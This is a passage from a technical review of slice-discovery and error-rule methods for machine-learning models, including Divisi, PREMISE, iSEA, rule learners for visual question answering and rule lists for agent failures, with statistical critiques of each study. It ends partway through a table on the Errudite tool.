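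A slice that covers 5% of the data has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one of the 100 sampled rows, however large the dataset is. For a slice that covers 1%, the chance is only 63%. The user can improve these odds by drawing the rows only from the model's errors. A slice with a coverage of 1% and a lift of 5 contains 5% of the errors, so its chance rises to 99.4%. The search may still miss a slice whose conditions look unpromising at first. On a dataset of 200,000 reviews with 2,000 features, Divisi was up to 100 times as fast as a lattice search.

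The user then sets how much weight error rate, error share, size and simplicity get, and the list reorders immediately. For another model of the census data, the first result was married people with no capital gains or losses. They made up 38% of the data, and the model was wrong on 25.3% of them, compared with 11.6% overall. These figures imply that the slice contained about 83% of all errors and that the error rate outside it was about 3%. Slice Finder had also ranked married people first, for a different model.

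Divisi computes the statistics it displays on a holdout set. But users also rank the rules by these statistics, so the rules they pick will still tend to look somewhat better than they are.

Sivaraman and colleagues asked 13 data scientists to use Divisi for about an hour each on a survey of airline passengers. One task was to find where a model mispredicted passengers' satisfaction. Eleven of the 13 ranked slices by how often the outcome of interest occurred, and seven also spent time favouring slices that contained a large share of all such cases. One participant wanted slices that covered about 10% of the data, contained as many errors as possible, and were defined by more than one condition but not too many. Participants did not have to combine such preferences into a single fixed weight before searching.

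Several participants found patterns they hadn't expected, such as the small role of flight delays in dissatisfaction. Five found the ranking controls confusing at first, and five wondered whether some of the patterns were due to chance or misleading correlations. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether Divisi leads to better conclusions than the participants' usual methods.

Users can also switch off a condition to see whether it matters. In a dataset of prompts for language models, both recorded responses were unsafe for 84% of prompts that contained words related to enforcement and words related to law. Removing the condition about enforcement lowered the figure to 52%, but removing the one about law lowered it only to 80%, so the rule is nearly as good with the enforcement condition alone.

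### Images with imperfect labels

Photographs don't come with columns for age or clothing, but another model can add them. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label photographs with attributes that safety experts might choose. It then ran SliceLine on the resulting table.

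Wrong labels can hide a weakness. Suppose a classifier fails on 64% of people with hats and 4% of people without. If only 60% of the photographs that CLIP labels "hat" really show one, the error rate in that group will be 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 4%, or 40%. Someone who knows how often the labels are right can reverse this calculation. The general formula is

true error rate = [e₁q₀ − e₀(1 − q₁)] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1),

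where e₁ and e₀ are the observed error rates with and without the label, and q₁ and q₀ are the shares of each group that CLIP labelled correctly. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimated these shares by having people check 60 images per attribute. If q₁ + q₀ is close to 1, the labels carry almost no information, and the program discards the slice.

One test used about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. An image classifier recognised 94.4% of them as people but often labelled people in hats as objects. The photographs also had human labels, so the corrections could be checked.

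| Slice | Observed error rate | Corrected | With human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |

The observed rates were all too low, and most of the corrected ones were too high. The formula relies on the classifier failing equally often on hats that CLIP recognises and hats that it misses, and the researchers found that such assumptions don't always hold. They consider an overestimate safer than an underestimate. The correction also improved the ranking. The top slice had been people with hats and pale skin, an attribute that CLIP labels badly. After the correction, the first seven slices included the six that ranked highest with human labels.

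In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) use a GPT model to choose attributes of the background, image quality and main object, and to label the images. They are less concerned about wrong labels, arguing that a few mislabelled images rarely change a slice's average. This is true if the labels are nearly perfect, but the hat example shows how far the average can move when they are not.

Searches can also produce false alarms when slices are small. HiBug2 examines combinations of three attributes that match as few as ten images, and reports those where the model performs at least 20 points below its overall level. It found 1,086 such slices for ResNet18, an image classifier tested on five kinds of bear. The classifier was 78% accurate on separate test images. At that accuracy, about one in 20 random groups of ten images would fall at least 20 points short by chance, so a search through thousands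 of combinations would produce many false alarms.

The slices were still somewhat useful for deciding which data to collect. Chen and colleagues added 10% more training images, chosen from the slices with the lowest accuracy, and accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen images raised it to 81.7%, so most of the gain came from having more data.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that when a separate model is used to describe a classifier's errors, even a correct description may have nothing to do with why the classifier failed. They work instead with classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use only those predictions to choose a label, such as "melanoma". Their method groups errors in which the classifier made similar mistakes about the concepts. It can also change one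 concept and check whether the label changes, which directly tests whether the classifier relied on that concept. But it works only for classifiers built this way, whereas the other methods need only a model's outputs.

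## Short lists of word patterns for question-answering errors

A search for error rules in text can treat every word as a condition, which gives it thousands of possible conditions, while a table of data about people has only a dozen or so columns. One weakness in the model then produces many rules. If a model often fails at counting, "how many", "how many are" and "how many people" will all have high error rates, because they match mostly the same questions. A reader may have to go through hundreds of redundant rules to learn about one problem.

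Two methods from 2022 are meant to avoid this, and both were tested on models that answer questions about pictures. PREMISE scores a whole list of word patterns by how compactly the list describes the data. A rule learner from the University of Texas learns rules in rounds, removing the questions that earlier rules cover.

### Judging a list by its length

Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, based PREMISE on the principle of minimum description length. By this principle, the best explanation of some data is the one that makes the explanation and the data together shortest to write down. One can picture a sender who has to transmit the words of every question to a receiver who already knows which questions the model got wrong. The sender may first transmit a list of patterns, which are sets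 of words, but includes a pattern only if it saves more bits than it takes to transmit.

The paper's toy example has five questions.

| Question | Model |
|---|---|
| How many ducks are in the picture? | Wrong |
| What are the ducks eating? | Wrong |
| How many roosters are in the puddle? | Wrong |
| Do you see ducks in the puddle? | Right |
| Are there many ducks playing? | Right |

If a word occurs in k of the five questions, specifying which ones takes log₂ C(5, k) bits, where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of five. "How" occurs in two questions and "many" in three, so each takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, for a total of 6.64 bits.

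With the pattern "how, many", the sender specifies both words at once. The pattern occurs in two of the three wrong questions and in neither of the right ones, and specifying which questions contain it takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 1, or 1.58 bits. The remaining "many", in the last question, takes another 2.32 bits. The total is 3.91 bits, a saving of 2.7. "Ducks" occurs in two of the three wrong questions and both of the right ones, so sending it separately for wrong and right questions saves only 0.7 bits.

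The list itself also takes up space. The example contains 16 different words, so naming two of them takes at least 8 bits. Five questions are too little evidence to justify the pattern. If each question appeared 20 times, the pattern would save about 66 bits and add fewer than 30, so it would be worth keeping.

The same calculation excludes redundant patterns. "How" alone matches the same two questions as "how, many" and has the same 100% error rate, so a ranking by error rate would list both. But once "how, many" has accounted for every "how", adding "how" as a second pattern would take another 1.58 bits, plus the bits needed to name it, and save none.

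### Alternatives and the search

A pattern can also contain alternatives, as in "what" together with exactly one of "color", "colors" and "colour". Without alternatives, the evidence for a problem with colours would be split among three weaker patterns. PREMISE takes its alternatives from each word's five nearest neighbours in FastText, a published set of word vectors that places words with related uses close together. It considers only words that rarely occur in the same question.

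Words grouped as neighbours are not always synonyms. For example, one pattern for a question-answering model combined "what" and "does" with one of "say", "like", "think", "know" and "want". A question about what a sign says tests reading, unlike one about what a dog wants.

PREMISE builds its list from the bottom up:

1. It starts with no patterns and encodes each word separately.
2. It proposes candidates, which can be single words, pairs of words, an existing pattern plus a word, or two existing patterns joined together. It skips combinations whose parts seldom occur together.
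3. It drops candidates that fail Fisher's exact test, a significance test, at the 1% level.
4. It adds the candidate that saves the most bits. If this merges existing patterns, it deletes the originals.
5. It repeats these steps until no candidate saves anything.

This finds a good list but not necessarily the shortest description. Unlike SliceLine, it doesn't require the user to choose a weight between size and error rate. In one set of experiments, PREMISE scored above 0.92 out of 1 with the significance test but only 0.3 to 0.4 without it, so description length alone let in many false patterns.

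### Tests with planted patterns

Hedderich and colleagues tested whether PREMISE finds the right patterns by planting known ones in artificial data. A typical dataset had 10,000 rows, 1,000 possible words and patterns of two to five words, with 90% of each pattern's planted occurrences in one of the two groups. They used an F1 score that gave partial credit for finding part of a pattern. PREMISE scored close to 1, while of two programs for finding unusual subgroups, one mostly scored below 0.4 and the other below 0.6. With patterns planted in real newspaper sentences, PREMISE scored above 0.92, or close to 0.9 if the patterns contained alternatives.

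The summary in *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) covers more than ten competing methods. Some, including Slice Finder, did not finish any run within 12 hours. The summary describes the remaining seven as performing poorly. This slightly understates the performance of GRAB, a rule miner, which recovered the planted patterns well in noisy text in the 2022 paper, though not as well as PREMISE.

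These tests favour PREMISE because the planted patterns are the kind it looks for. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) set a harder task. They took emails written by a language model, replaced formal phrases with informal ones in half of them, and tested whether each method could find the replacements. PREMISE had an F1 score of 0.37, and the three other methods that could handle the data scored 0. PREMISE often found only part of a phrase, such as "hope", "email", "finds" and "well" without "I" and "you". With partial credit, its precision was 0.9 and its recall 0.7. In another test, it missed many of the less frequent changes. A pattern on PREMISE's list is therefore good evidence of a real difference, but the list may leave out other real differences.

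### Two models that answer questions about pictures

Hedderich and colleagues then applied PREMISE to the errors of two real models. Visual7W, from 2016, chose the correct answer from four options for 54% of questions. LXMERT, from 2019, answered 70% of its questions correctly. The table shows how many patterns PREMISE and five of the other methods returned.

| Method | Visual7W | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|
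| PREMISE | 55 | 75 |
| Decision tree | 4,309 | 3,371 |
| SPuManTE (significance tests) | 575 | 951 |
| Subgroup discovery, with a limit of 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CLASSY (ordered rule list) | 19 | 36 |
| Cortana (subgroup discovery) | 15 | 2 |

Of PREMISE's patterns, 29 for Visual7W and 41 for LXMERT were associated with errors, and the rest with correct answers. Some other methods produced even shorter but less informative lists. Most of CLASSY's patterns were single words, and Cortana's were still partly redundant.

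Visual7W had trouble with counting ("how, many"), colours and positions ("on, top, of"). LXMERT also had trouble with counting, as well as with names, prices and letters. PREMISE returned no colour patterns for LXMERT, which Hedderich and colleagues tentatively read as progress. But the two models answered different sets of questions, and PREMISE can miss patterns. The published tables give an example question for each pattern but not its error rate or support, so they don't show how often LXMERT fails at counting.

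Some patterns for correct answers showed where the model's accuracy overstated its ability, which a search for error rules alone would have missed. The Visual7W model did well on questions with "who", "took" and a word for a photograph, because the answer in the dataset was nearly always "photographer". It also did well on questions with "clock" and "time". Its vocabulary lacked most clock times, so the recorded answer was usually the placeholder for an unknown word, and the model could be marked correct without reading the clock.

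### Training on sentences that match the patterns

Hedderich and colleagues also tested whether the patterns help repair a model. They used a neural network that finds the names of people, places and organisations in text. Its F1 score was 0.93 on the kind of text it was trained on, but 0.61 on OntoNotes, a more varied collection.

PREMISE found 190 patterns in under four hours. Anchors for all the errors took several days to compute and gave 4,100 different patterns, many of them long and specific to one sentence. Some of PREMISE's patterns reflected differences between the datasets, not weaknesses in the network. For example, "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" pointed to passages from the Bible in which nobody had marked the names.

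The researchers took the top 50 patterns and sampled five matching training sentences for each. Two patterns had no matches, which left 240 sentences. Further training on these sentences raised the F1 score from 0.61 to 0.67, but training on randomly chosen sentences raised it only to 0.62. These scores are averages over 20 repetitions with standard errors of 0.005 or less, so the difference is not due to a lucky sample.

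The patterns were useful for choosing training data, but some of the gain may come from the network learning OntoNotes' conventions, such as leaving biblical names unmarked, rather than getting better at recognising names. The experiment also didn't compare the sentences chosen using the patterns with randomly chosen sentences that the network got wrong, so it doesn't show how much the patterns add to knowing where the errors are.

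### Rules with at least 60% precision

In *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022) set a minimum precision instead. They tested ViLBERT on questions about pictures and RoBERTa, a language model, on multiple-choice questions about common sense.

Their conditions go beyond the words in the question. They include words in the correct answer, objects that a detection program found in the picture, and words in an automatic caption. They also include broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, so an answer of "Texas" also meets the condition "American state". The procedure is as follows:

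1. The program splits the data into groups, such as questions that begin with "what time".
2. In each group, it selects the 100 features most strongly associated with errors.
3. A rule learner called SkopeRules looks for combinations of these features with a precision of at least 60%.
4. The program removes the examples that the new rules cover and returns to the second step, for up to 50 rounds.
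5. It tests all the rules on a tenth of the data that it had held back, and deletes those with a precision below 60% there.

This gave 404 rules for ViLBERT, which together covered 14.1% of its errors, and 81 rules for RoBERTa, which covered 60.8%.

| Model | Conditions | Error rate | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | Begins with "what time"; clock in the picture | 90.7% | 1.73% |
| ViLBERT | Begins with "what"; mentions letters | 82.7% | 0.40% |
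| ViLBERT | Begins with "where are the"; mentions clothing | 100% | 0.02% |
| RoBERTa | Correct answer includes an American state | 70% | 4.24% |
| RoBERTa | Correct answer includes "kitchen" | 100% | 1.41% |

The paper labels the last column "coverage" without defining it, but it appears to be the share of the model's errors that each rule covers. RoBERTa's figures fit exactly if the model made 283 errors, of which the two rules cover 12 and 4. The 100% error rate for "kitchen" would then be based on only four questions, and the lower bound of its 95% Wilson interval would be 51%. The held-back tenth of the data would contain, on average, less than one of those four questions, so it could barely test the rule.

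Some rules revealed faults in the scoring. Asked where an apple was, ViLBERT answered "table" and got no credit because the expected answer was "on desk". Full credit required an exact match with at least three of ten human answers, and people describe places in many ways.

### Small gains from acting on the rules

Many of the rules for ViLBERT were about text in images, such as signs and the numbers on sports shirts. Gao and colleagues used 40 of these rules to choose which questions to send to M4C, a model designed to read text in images. ViLBERT answered the rest.

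| Data | ViLBERT alone | With M4C for matching questions |
|---|---|---|
| Development set | 68.75% | 69.44% |
| Test set, development part | 69.47% | 69.64% |
| Test set, standard part | 69.64% | 69.82% |

The gain was 0.69 points on the development set but less than 0.2 on the test questions. The test figures are more reliable because the rules came from the development set. The rules matched only 3.86% of the test questions, so a gain of 0.17 points overall means about 4 points on the questions that went to M4C. The rules did identify questions where a specialist model helped, but too few to change the overall score much.

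For RoBERTa, the researchers chose 11 rules, collected Wikipedia sentences about the rules' topics and trained the model further on those sentences. Accuracy on the test set rose from 72.1% to 72.45%. They did not train the model on the same amount of randomly chosen Wikipedia text for comparison, so the gain may have little to do with the rules.

### What each method keeps

The two methods favour different "how many" rules in the invented example. A 60% threshold keeps Rule B (70% errors on 20 questions) and rejects Rule A (36% on 100). Description length slightly favours Rule A. Sending its matches separately for wrong and right answers saves about 36 bits, compared with 30 for Rule B, which also takes more bits to name.

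A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the baseline error rate, so a very accurate model may have serious weaknesses that never reach the threshold. Gao and colleagues deliberately accept low coverage. They argue that describing some errors precisely is more useful for error analysis than catching most of them with many false alarms.

Their rounds also remove less redundancy than PREMISE does, because rules from the same round can still overlap. At least 12 of the 40 rules for reading text apply to questions that begin with "what number is". One of these requires at least three people in the picture and another at least six, so the second adds nothing to the first. An engineer could probably replace all 12 with one rule about numbers.

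In *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models*, Yang, Cornelio and colleagues (2025) use rules to check the equations that a language model writes for a word problem. The rules look for signs of error, such as too many equations. Users can decide how many false alarms to accept by changing a setting that controls how readily the program flags an answer and asks a model to correct it. When the program flagged about a third of the answers, it kept over 90% of the accuracy that it reached by asking for corrections to all of them.

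### Rules that also correct the model

A high error rate doesn't show what the right answer would have been. In *Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models*, Suzuki, Iwashita and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for correction rules, which change the model's output on a slice. Their models give each example a score between −1 and 1 and predict "yes" if the score is above 0. A rule might add 0.3 to the score of everyone under 20.

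Confidence is redefined here as the share of changed predictions that become correct. If a rule turns 18 wrong predictions into right ones and 2 right ones into wrong ones, its confidence is 90%. Support is the share of the model's errors in one direction, such as wrong "no" predictions, that the rule corrects. A slice with many errors may have no useful correction if its right and wrong predictions have similar scores.

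Suzuki and colleagues argue that a short list may leave out rules a developer needs, so their program returns every rule that meets minimum levels of support and confidence. In almost all their experiments on tables of data, it returned over 100 times as many rules as PREMISE and two tree-based methods. In each table, they also planted ten regions where the data had changed since training. The full list matched these regions best, and PREMISE failed to recover them.

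This comparison favored long lists because it counted only the best match on the list for each region. A program with thousands of rules had thousands of chances to match and no penalty for the wrong ones. But length was not the only reason for the result, because the list still beat the tree-based methods in almost all cases after the researchers grouped similar rules and kept at most 100 representatives.

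Correcting errors is harder when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose that on one slice the model answers "2" and is right 40% of the time, while the next most likely answer, "3", is right 25% of the time. A rule can correctly warn that "2" is usually wrong, but replacing it with "3" would lower accuracy on the slice to 25%. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) uses this reasoning to explain why detecting errors had been easier than correcting them in earlier experiments. The paper also proves that withholding the answers in a slice raises precision whenever the slice's error rate is above the baseline. For instance, withholding answers to Rule A's questions would raise accuracy on the answered questions from 88% to 90.7%.

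### Rules from the failures of agents

Recent work applies short rule lists to agents, which are language models that use tools such as databases to carry out tasks in many steps. In *RIMRULE*, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed a language model an agent's failed attempt alongside a correct one and asked it to write a rule that would have prevented the failure. According to one rule, when a question is about a person's maternal grandfather, the agent should first look up the person's mother and then look up her father. The if-part of these rules describes where the agent fails, as in a usual error rule, but the then-part is an instruction.

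RIMRULE starts with all the proposed rules and deletes or generalises them while this shortens the total description. If the rules H correct k out of n failures, the length is

α × (total length of the rules) − [k log(k/n) + (n − k) log(1 − k/n)],

where α sets the price of length. The second part is large when k is near half of n and zero when the rules correct either all failures or none. With 100 failures, going from 70 corrections to 69 adds about 1.2 bits, but going from 30 to 29 saves about 1.2 bits. The formula therefore rewards deleting useful rules if the list corrects fewer than half of the failures. The researchers acknowledge that correcting nothing would minimise this part, and rely on starting from a list that already corrects many failures.

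In the main test, which used a small Llama 3.2 model, the method worked despite this weakness. The table shows accuracy on two collections of tasks.

| | ToolHop: rules | ToolHop: accuracy | BFCL: rules | BFCL: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 26.5% | 0 | 50.1% |
| All proposed rules | 72 | 27.6% | 151 | 54.8% |
| After shortening | 67 | 31.1% | 121 | 56.6% |

Asking a language model to merge the rules instead gave 27.5% and 52.1%, so checking each deletion against actual failures made a real difference. Lists of 67 and 121 rules are still a lot for a person to read, but the method doesn't need shorter ones because the agent sees only the rules that seem relevant to its current task.

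*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a much shorter list for a different purpose, to stop an agent that is likely to fail. Its program built seven rules, with ten conditions in total, from a pool of 5,356 conditions such as repeated actions or tool errors. The program checks the rules at every step and stops the agent once they have matched often enough. On 120 software tasks, it stopped 29 of the 98 attempts that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, which reduced the text the model processed by 34%.

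The agent failed in 82% of all attempts, so even stopping it at random would usually have been right. Of the attempts that the rules stopped, 91% would have failed, a lift of only 1.1. The 95% intervals are 21% to 39% for the share of failures stopped and 5% to 33% for the share of successes stopped. They overlap considerably, so a larger test is needed to show whether the rules stop a larger share of failures than of successes.

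## iSEA: an interactive list of error rules for text classifiers

*iSEA*, by Jun Yuan, Jesse Vig and Nazneen Rajani, presents a program that finds error rules for text classifiers and then helps the user investigate why each rule holds, which PREMISE leaves to the engineer. The user can read the documents that match a rule, change its conditions or write a new rule. Beside each rule, iSEA displays its support, its error rate, and either a p-value or a 95% interval for the error rate.

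### Words, concepts and general properties

iSEA has three kinds of condition. The first is that a text contains a certain token, which here means a word or a phrase of two or three words, such as "want to be".

The second is that a text contains at least one word from a group of related words, which Yuan, Vig and Rajani call a concept. "Delicious", "tasty" and "yummy" could form one concept, and the names of countries another. Concepts work like the alternatives in PREMISE's patterns, except that PREMISE chooses the words automatically and iSEA's users type in their own lists. Users therefore need concepts mainly to test their own ideas.

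The third kind concerns general properties of a text, such as its length or its share of pronouns. For tasks that compare two sentences, one such property is how many words the sentences have in common.

### How the program finds its rules

The automatic search has four steps:

1. The program trains a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, to predict which documents the classifier gets wrong. Each tree may ask at most three questions in a row.
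2. It keeps only the tokens that the forest found useful, usually fewer than 500. General properties skip these first two steps because there are few of them.
3. It measures the error rate for each remaining condition and for combinations of conditions. It keeps rules that match at least 5% of the data and have an error rate above the baseline.
4. It calculates a p-value and a 95% interval for each of these rules.

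The forest makes the search much smaller. With 10,000 words and phrases there are about 50 million pairs, but with 500 there are only 124,750. But a forest of such shallow trees can miss a word that matters only in combination with another.

The minimum support of 5% is high for text. In the invented example about counting, iSEA would keep Rule A, which matches 10% of the questions, and drop Rule B, which matches 2% but has almost twice the error rate. Many of the words that occur in at least 5% of documents are prepositions and pronouns, which reveal little about a text's subject. One rule in the paper's Twitter example has the condition "kim jong un". That name would have to appear in at least 5% of the tweets to meet the threshold, so the example may have used a lower one.

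### Four choices about presentation

Yuan, Vig and Rajani limit rules to two conditions. Longer rules are harder to read, and their error rates are unreliable because few documents contain several particular words at once. But if errors are concentrated in a group that takes three conditions to describe, a two-condition rule also covers documents outside that group, so its error rate understates the problem. The paper is inconsistent about the limit, since its description of the search mentions combinations of "two or three features". Perhaps the program tests rules with three conditions but doesn't list them. A later section covers experiments on how much rule length slows readers down.

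The second choice is to show whether a high error rate could be due to chance. For the 95% interval, the program repeatedly draws random samples from the documents in a slice, allowing repeats, and calculates the error rate of each sample. The interval contains the middle 95% of these rates. For the p-value, the paper says the hypothesis being tested is that the slice has a higher error rate than the baseline. This is presumably a mistake, since a small p-value would then be evidence against the rule, whereas in the interface it is evidence that the difference is real.

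These figures look more convincing than they should because the program calculates them from the same data it searched. The forest makes this worse by selecting words that happen to occur alongside errors in this dataset. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common mistakes, warns that p-values and intervals lose even their limited meaning when people select results by significance. iSEA doesn't correct for the number of rules it tests or check those rules on a holdout set.

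The third choice is to divide general properties into coarse ranges. A condition such as "longer than 23 words" is hard to interpret for someone who doesn't know how long the other documents are, so iSEA calls the bottom tenth of values "low", the top tenth "high" and everything between "medium". These ranges can hide where a problem begins. Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of texts in the longest three tenths of a dataset and on 10% of the rest, which makes the baseline 16%. The "high" group would have an error rate of 30%, but the "medium" group would average 15%, which is below the baseline, and so would not appear on the list. A reader would learn about only a third of the texts with the higher error rate.

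Finally, iSEA leaves out negative conditions, such as "does not contain 'blue'", because they are hard to connect to an idea or a remedy. This is reasonable for most single words, but an absence can matter, as with the purses without visible buckles. Yuan, Vig and Rajani accept that negative conditions may be useful for other kinds of data.

### "Island" and "financial"

The paper's main example follows an imaginary developer, Alice, who works with a real model and real data. The model is DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. It reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). Alice trains it on sentences from government documents, and it is 80% accurate on that kind of text but 72% accurate on text about travel.

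"Island" is first on iSEA's list of words with high error rates. When Alice selects the rule, she learns that only 15 training examples contained the word and that most of the model's errors in this slice were "neutral" predictions. She then reads the sentences. In one, the model seems not to have connected a "botanical estate" with flowers. In another, it seems to have lacked the information that the Greek island of Milos isn't in Africa. Both errors could have occurred because government documents rarely cover these subjects.

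This explanation doesn't fit a third error in the same slice, where the model apparently failed to connect "financial center" with banks and financial institutions. Alice writes a new rule, "contains 'financial'", and finds that the word occurs more than 1,000 times in the training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary is an unlikely cause. The model may instead have learned poorly from the examples it saw. She decides to train the model more on geography and to look at further errors involving finance.

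The two word counts help to separate the possible causes, but they don't show which one is right. DistilBERT was trained on general text before Alice trained it, and that text probably contained "island" far more than 15 times. She also bases her explanations on a few sentences. A better test would be to train the model on more sentences about islands and check whether this reduces its errors on such sentences more than the same amount of other training does. The paper doesn't report such a test.

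### Using SHAP values to check a rule

A word in a rule may cause the errors or merely occur in the same texts as the cause. To help users tell the difference, iSEA uses SHAP values to score how much each word influenced a prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP values on Shapley values. Pastor and colleagues used Shapley values to divide a subgroup's divergence among its conditions, whereas SHAP divides a single prediction among the words of a text.

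The SHAP values of a text's words add up to the difference between the model's output for that text and its average output. If a model on average gives tweets a 30% probability of being negative and gives one tweet 80%, the values for that tweet add up to 50 percentage points. A word's value is positive if the word made the label more likely and negative if it made the label less likely.

To summarise a slice, iSEA takes the three words with the largest SHAP values, positive or negative, in each document. For each word, it then counts the documents that the word pushed towards a label and those it pushed away, and shows the counts as bars. If the word in a rule hardly appears in this chart, it probably had little direct influence on the predictions. However, the counts don't reflect the size of each push, and a word that always ranks fourth would not appear.

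The paper's second imaginary user, a product manager called Bob, checks a model that labels tweets positive, neutral or negative. One of its error rules is "contains 'isis'". The word was rare in the training tweets from 2013 to 2016 but more common in the test tweets from 2017. The bars show that "isis" pushed predictions towards "negative" and away from "positive". Several of the tweets only passed on news and should have been labelled "neutral", so the model seems to have learned too strong a link between "isis" and "negative" from a few examples. "Kim jong un" never occurred in the training tweets, and the model tended to label tweets containing it "neutral". The two unfamiliar names led to different mistakes, so knowing that a word is rare is not enough to predict how the model will go wrong.

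*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar pattern in software that detects toxic comments. In some wrongly flagged comments, SHAP highlighted single words, such as swear words or political terms, that were not toxic in context.

SHAP values explain a prediction, whether or not it is correct. "Isis" might push just as strongly towards "negative" in tweets that are negative, so a user should compare the right and wrong predictions in a slice. SHAP is also less suited to errors like those in the "island" slice, where the problem may be a connection the model failed to make. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a different scoring method to study such failures in small Qwen3 language models. They asked why a model chose a wrong token over a specific alternative that would have led to a correct answer. The most common pattern was too little weight on relevant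 words. For example, the smallest model used a comma despite an instruction not to use commas, and the word "commas" had not counted against that choice. On three of four benchmarks, word scores alone showed the problem in most of the cases they studied, but many errors in mathematics remained unexplained. The method also required a clear pair of tokens to compare, which they found for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

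Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP can be no better than random guessing at showing whether a small change to a feature would affect the output. Two models can have identical SHAP values for an input yet respond in opposite ways to such a change. The proof concerns features with many possible values, so it doesn't directly cover a word that is either present or absent. In experiments on GPT-2, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) found that SHAP and two related methods largely agreed about which features inside the model mattered, but were poor guides to what happened when the researchers changed those features.

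Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs instead. Bob could replace "isis" with the name of another organisation in the same tweets and count how many labels change. This would test the suspected cause more directly than the bars do.

### Overlapping intervals for three groups of pronouns

Bob also notices that the model does badly on tweets with many pronouns, and he wants to know whether gender makes a difference. He creates concepts for female pronouns, male pronouns, and non-binary or plural pronouns. Tweets with female pronouns have the highest error rate, but its 95% interval overlaps the other two. Yuan, Vig and Rajani conclude that the differences are not significant but recommend further analysis.

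That conclusion doesn't follow, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is significant. Suppose the model is wrong on 36% of 400 tweets with female pronouns and on 30% of 1,000 with male pronouns. By the usual approximation, the intervals run from 31.3% to 40.7% and from 27.2% to 32.8%, so they overlap. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 400 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points.

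The difference of 6 points is 2.1 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.03 and a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 11.5 points. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives a similar example and recommends testing the difference itself. A difference can be significant even when the two 95% intervals overlap, but if they don't overlap, it is significant at the 5% level.

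A tweet can contain both "she" and "he" and so belong to two of the groups Bob is comparing, but the formula is meant for groups with no tweets in common. He could leave out the shared tweets before comparing the rest.

### Three interviews

Yuan, Vig and Rajani tested iSEA with three research engineers from a software company, all specialists in language processing. Each engineer used the tool to look for errors in the Twitter model during a 45-minute remote interview. All three completed the task, and they spent most of their time reading tweets and thinking about the SHAP values.

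Two of the three engineers named the list of rules among the most useful features, and one of them said it guided further exploration. Two also built concepts from words they had seen in the rules. The automatic search therefore gave the engineers ideas, even when they went on to write their own conditions.

One engineer found some rules hard to interpret, such as those about prepositions. Yuan, Vig and Rajani suggest that "from" and "after" may indicate problems with place and time, while other prepositions may be noise that the program should filter out. The minimum support probably contributes to the difficulty, because prepositions are frequent enough to meet it and most informative words are not.

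Reading the tweets in iSEA led two engineers to suspect that some had the wrong labels. If so, the rules for those slices describe mistakes by the people who labelled the data, and retraining the model to match the labels would make it worse. An error rate and a p-value can't reveal this, because a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong.

The interviews show that specialists can use iSEA, but they included only three participants and no comparison with another tool, so they don't show that it leads specialists to better conclusions than their usual methods. The researchers invented Alice and Bob and knew the software well, so the characters' success is weak evidence of what other people would find. Yuan, Vig and Rajani also claim that people without technical training could use iSEA, but two of the specialists thought that other users might not understand terms such as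 "SHAP value" and "subpopulation".

Conditions based on words also miss context. "This is not her best work" has almost the same words as "This is her best work and not to be missed", but the opposite meaning. Some later tools group examples by meaning instead. *SEAL* first finds groups with many errors and then uses a language model to describe them. *VibE* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for image models that lets users search for a phrase such as "plant container with hole". It can find things that nobody has labelled, but searches involving negation or numbers, such as "not wearing hat" and "two bananas", are unreliable. It is also harder to say exactly which images belong to a group, because this depends on a similarity score and a threshold.

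### Errudite: rules written by the user

With Errudite (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), users write error rules themselves in a query language. The program makes some suggestions but doesn't search for rules by itself. Yuan, Vig and Rajani object that users must learn this language and must already suspect what is wrong. But Errudite can express conditions that iSEA's search can't, such as "the model's answer and the correct answer are both names of people".

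Wu and colleagues tested it on BiDAF, a 2016 model that answers questions by picking out words from a passage. When asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF chose John Debney, who had arranged the 1996 version, instead of Murray Gold. Four of the ten people in their user study independently suspected that the model was easily distracted by other names or numbers of the right type. A query found 192 such errors, or 5.7% of the total, which seems to support their suspicion.

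But these 192 answers are all wrong only because the query excluded correct ones. To test the idea, Wu and colleagues removed that condition and added the others one at a time.

| Questions | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| All | 68% |
| The correct answer is an entity, such as a person or date | 80% |
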